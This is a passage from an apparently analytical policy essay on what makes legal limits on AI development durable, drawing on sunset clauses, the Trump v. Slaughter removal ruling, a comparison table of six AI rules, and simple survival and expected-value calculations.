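Half of the safer limits would be gone after about 13.5 years, and half of the riskier ones after a little over four. Several small threats can also combine to move a limit from the safer group to the riskier one. If repeal, preemption and non-enforcement each have an independent 5 per cent chance of ending a limit every year, its chance of lasting ten years is 0.95³⁰, or about 21 per cent.

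Old limits can also look safer than they are. Suppose half of all limits have a 5 per cent chance of ending each year and the other half have a 15 per cent chance. The average risk is 10 per cent at the start. After ten years, about three-quarters of the surviving limits come from the safer group, and the average risk has fallen to about 7.5 per cent. No individual limit has become safer, so a low rate of failure among ten-year-old limits does not show that new ones will fail as rarely.

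### Sunset clauses

A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Jacob Gersen's *Temporary Legislation* (2007) treats such laws as a way to decide in stages. The legislature can act on a new risk while its information is poor, then decide again when it knows more. The clause also requires the law's supporters to assemble a majority to keep it, instead of leaving opponents to assemble one to repeal it.

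Congress passed the independent counsel law in 1978, after Watergate, so that a prosecutor outside the president's control could investigate senior officials. A panel of judges chose the prosecutor, whom the attorney general could dismiss only for good cause. Republicans came to dislike the law during the Iran–Contra investigation of the Reagan administration, and Democrats during Kenneth Starr's investigation of President Clinton. By 1999 both Clinton's attorney general and Starr were telling Congress not to renew the law, and Congress let it expire that June. The Justice Department replaced it with internal rules that gave the attorney general more control.

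Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the government collect the messages of foreigners abroad from American companies without an individual warrant, including their messages to Americans. Congress created the power in 2008 with an expiry date, but renewed it in 2012, 2018 and 2024. Critics used these deadlines to win some restrictions on how the FBI searches the data. In 2024 a proposal to require a warrant for searches about Americans failed in the House on a 212 to 212 tie. A lapse would not have stopped collection at once, because the surveillance court's approvals last up to a year.

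The intelligence agencies use Section 702 every day and can tell Congress what they would lose without it. No permanent agency depended on the independent counsel law, and its use had hurt both parties. The effect of a sunset clause on an AI limit could therefore depend heavily on who benefits from the limit. The National Security Agency would probably fight to keep a compulsory review that gave it an early look at every powerful model. A duty that only restrained developers would have fewer supporters in government when it came up for renewal.

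### Independent regulators after *Trump v. Slaughter*

Congress used to protect a regulator from the next president by forbidding presidents to dismiss its leaders without good cause. On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court removed that protection from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in *Trump v. Slaughter*. President Trump had dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic commissioner, without claiming she had done anything wrong.

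The vote was six to three, and the majority overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision that had allowed such protections. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the majority reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, so anyone else who uses it must answer to the president, who can enforce this by dismissing them. In its view, an agency uses executive power when it issues binding rules, decides cases or sues people on the government's behalf.

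A federal body that licensed or suspended AI models would do at least some of these things, so Congress probably could not protect its leaders from dismissal. The FTC's inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic now depends on commissioners the president can remove at will.

The Federal Reserve is an exception, at least for now. In *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day, the Court let Fed governor Lisa Cook keep her job while her case continued, by a vote of five to four according to Texas Standard. The Congressional Research Service reads the decision as upholding the governors' protection because of the Fed's "distinct historical tradition". Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, calls the ruling narrow and emphasises that the administration had not let Cook answer the charges against her. The governors who voted on the Wells Fargo cap therefore had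 more job security than the head of a new AI agency could expect. Congress could try to place an AI regulator inside the Fed, but the dissenters in *Slaughter* objected that nobody knows how closely the Fed must resemble its historical predecessors to keep its exemption.

The majority's best argument is accountability, because voters can punish a president for a regulator's mistakes but can do little to an independent commissioner. The Regulatory Review's *Article II Removal Power and the Roberts Court's Reckless Hubris* (2026) accuses the majority of picking its historical evidence to suit its conclusion. Whoever is right about the history, the decision makes a federal limit depend more on the next presidential election. It also lets a president who wants stricter limits replace reluctant regulators immediately.

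The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could require a quorum or a supermajority before a commission acts. If each party holds some of the seats, a supermajority rule would give the minority a say. But the president can dismiss minority members or leave their seats empty, and the commission might then be unable to act. The effect would depend on which rule applies by default, because the commission could neither weaken an existing limit nor suspend a dangerous model.

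Congress can also create bodies to help with its own work. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that Congress may make these bodies independent but may not "foist" them on the president, HR Dive reports. An office of Congress could test models and publish the results, much as the Government Accountability Office audits agencies, but it could not order a developer to withdraw a model. The ruling does not cover state regulators, because it concerns the president's power over federal officials.

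### Five conditions and the AI record

The theories and studies suggest five conditions that should help a limit last:

- several institutions have to agree before anyone can remove it;
- some organisations would lose money or influence if it ended;
- its enforcer has a source of money that opponents cannot easily cut;
- the public can see the limit in use;
- it costs developers too little to justify a long campaign against it.

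The funding condition is still untested. New York's law makes developers pay for its new office, but the law doesn't take effect until January 2027. The table uses the other four conditions to compare six public limits.

| Limit | Legal form | Support from companies | Visible use | Cost to companies | By December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's reporting duty | Executive order | Little | One compulsory survey | Low | Revoked |
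| AI Diffusion Rule | Agency regulation | Little | None | High | Never enforced |
| Colorado's 2024 AI Act | State law | Little | None | High | Replaced |
| EU duties for high-risk systems | EU law | Little | None | High | Postponed |
| EU powers over general-purpose models | EU law | Most relevant developers signed the Code | Requests for information | Moderate | In force |
| California's SB 53 | State law | Anthropic endorsed it | No known lawsuit | Low | In force |

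The ratings for support and cost are rough judgements, but they suggest that legal form helps a limit last without being enough, since lawmakers replaced Colorado's law and postponed part of the EU's. All three limits with a high cost faced setbacks. Biden's duty cost little to comply with, but it was the easiest of the six to remove.

It is harder to judge whether visible use helps a limit last. Three of the failed limits were never used because officials or lawmakers abandoned or postponed them first, so the lack of use may be a result of their weakness rather than a cause of it. Use can also create enemies, as it did for the independent counsel law. Use probably helps only when the people who benefit can see that they have benefited.

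These six limits are too few and too new to establish any of this, and someone else might rate them differently. Illinois will offer a better test when its annual audits begin in 2028. If Patashnik is right, repeal should become harder once audit firms earn money from the audits. The White House Accord tests whether legal form matters, because any company can abandon it without a vote. If the accord still shapes releases after SB 53 is gone, legal form matters less than these theories imply.

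Judging by the record so far, the limits that last may be the ones that change developers' behaviour least. SB 53, for example, may have survived partly because a developer can obey it without ever delaying a release.

### When a durable limit is a mistake

A limit that lasts for decades can do harm if the technology changes. In the 1990s, the United States generally restricted exports of software with encryption keys longer than 40 bits. In January 1997, a graduate student, Ian Goldberg, broke a 40-bit key in three and a half hours. The outdated limit left foreign customers of American software with weak protection, but the government did not substantially relax the rules until 2000.

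AI changes faster still. OpenAI released two generations of its main model within two months in 2026, so Kydland and Prescott's two-year delay could leave regulators applying a rule to models that hardly anyone used. Fischer (1988) explains that discretion seemed better than rules until 1977 because a policymaker could always choose to do what a good rule would have required. Kydland and Prescott showed that this argument was incomplete, but flexibility is still more valuable when nobody can predict what the right rule will be.

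A simple calculation with invented figures shows how long an unreviewed limit should last. Suppose a limit does 10 units of good a year while it suits the technology and 10 units of harm a year once it is obsolete. Each year there is a 20 per cent chance that it becomes obsolete. After *t* years, its expected value per year is

10 × 0.8ᵗ − 10 × (1 − 0.8ᵗ) = 20 × 0.8ᵗ − 10,

which becomes negative after about 3.1 years. If an obsolete limit does only half as much harm, the limit is worth keeping for about 4.9 years. A good review can do better than either date, because the legislature can keep the limits that still work and remove the others.

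Lawmakers can also make some parts of a limit more permanent than others. A duty to test models before release will probably stay sensible longer than a particular computing threshold or list of tests. Congress could put the duty in a permanent law and let an agency update the numbers, as one would every year under the AI Kill Switch Act. That agency could also raise the threshold until it covered no models, so Congress might let it lower the threshold immediately but require published evidence and a waiting period before raising it. To keep a hasty change from becoming permanent, the lower threshold could expire after a year unless the agency justified it again with new tests.
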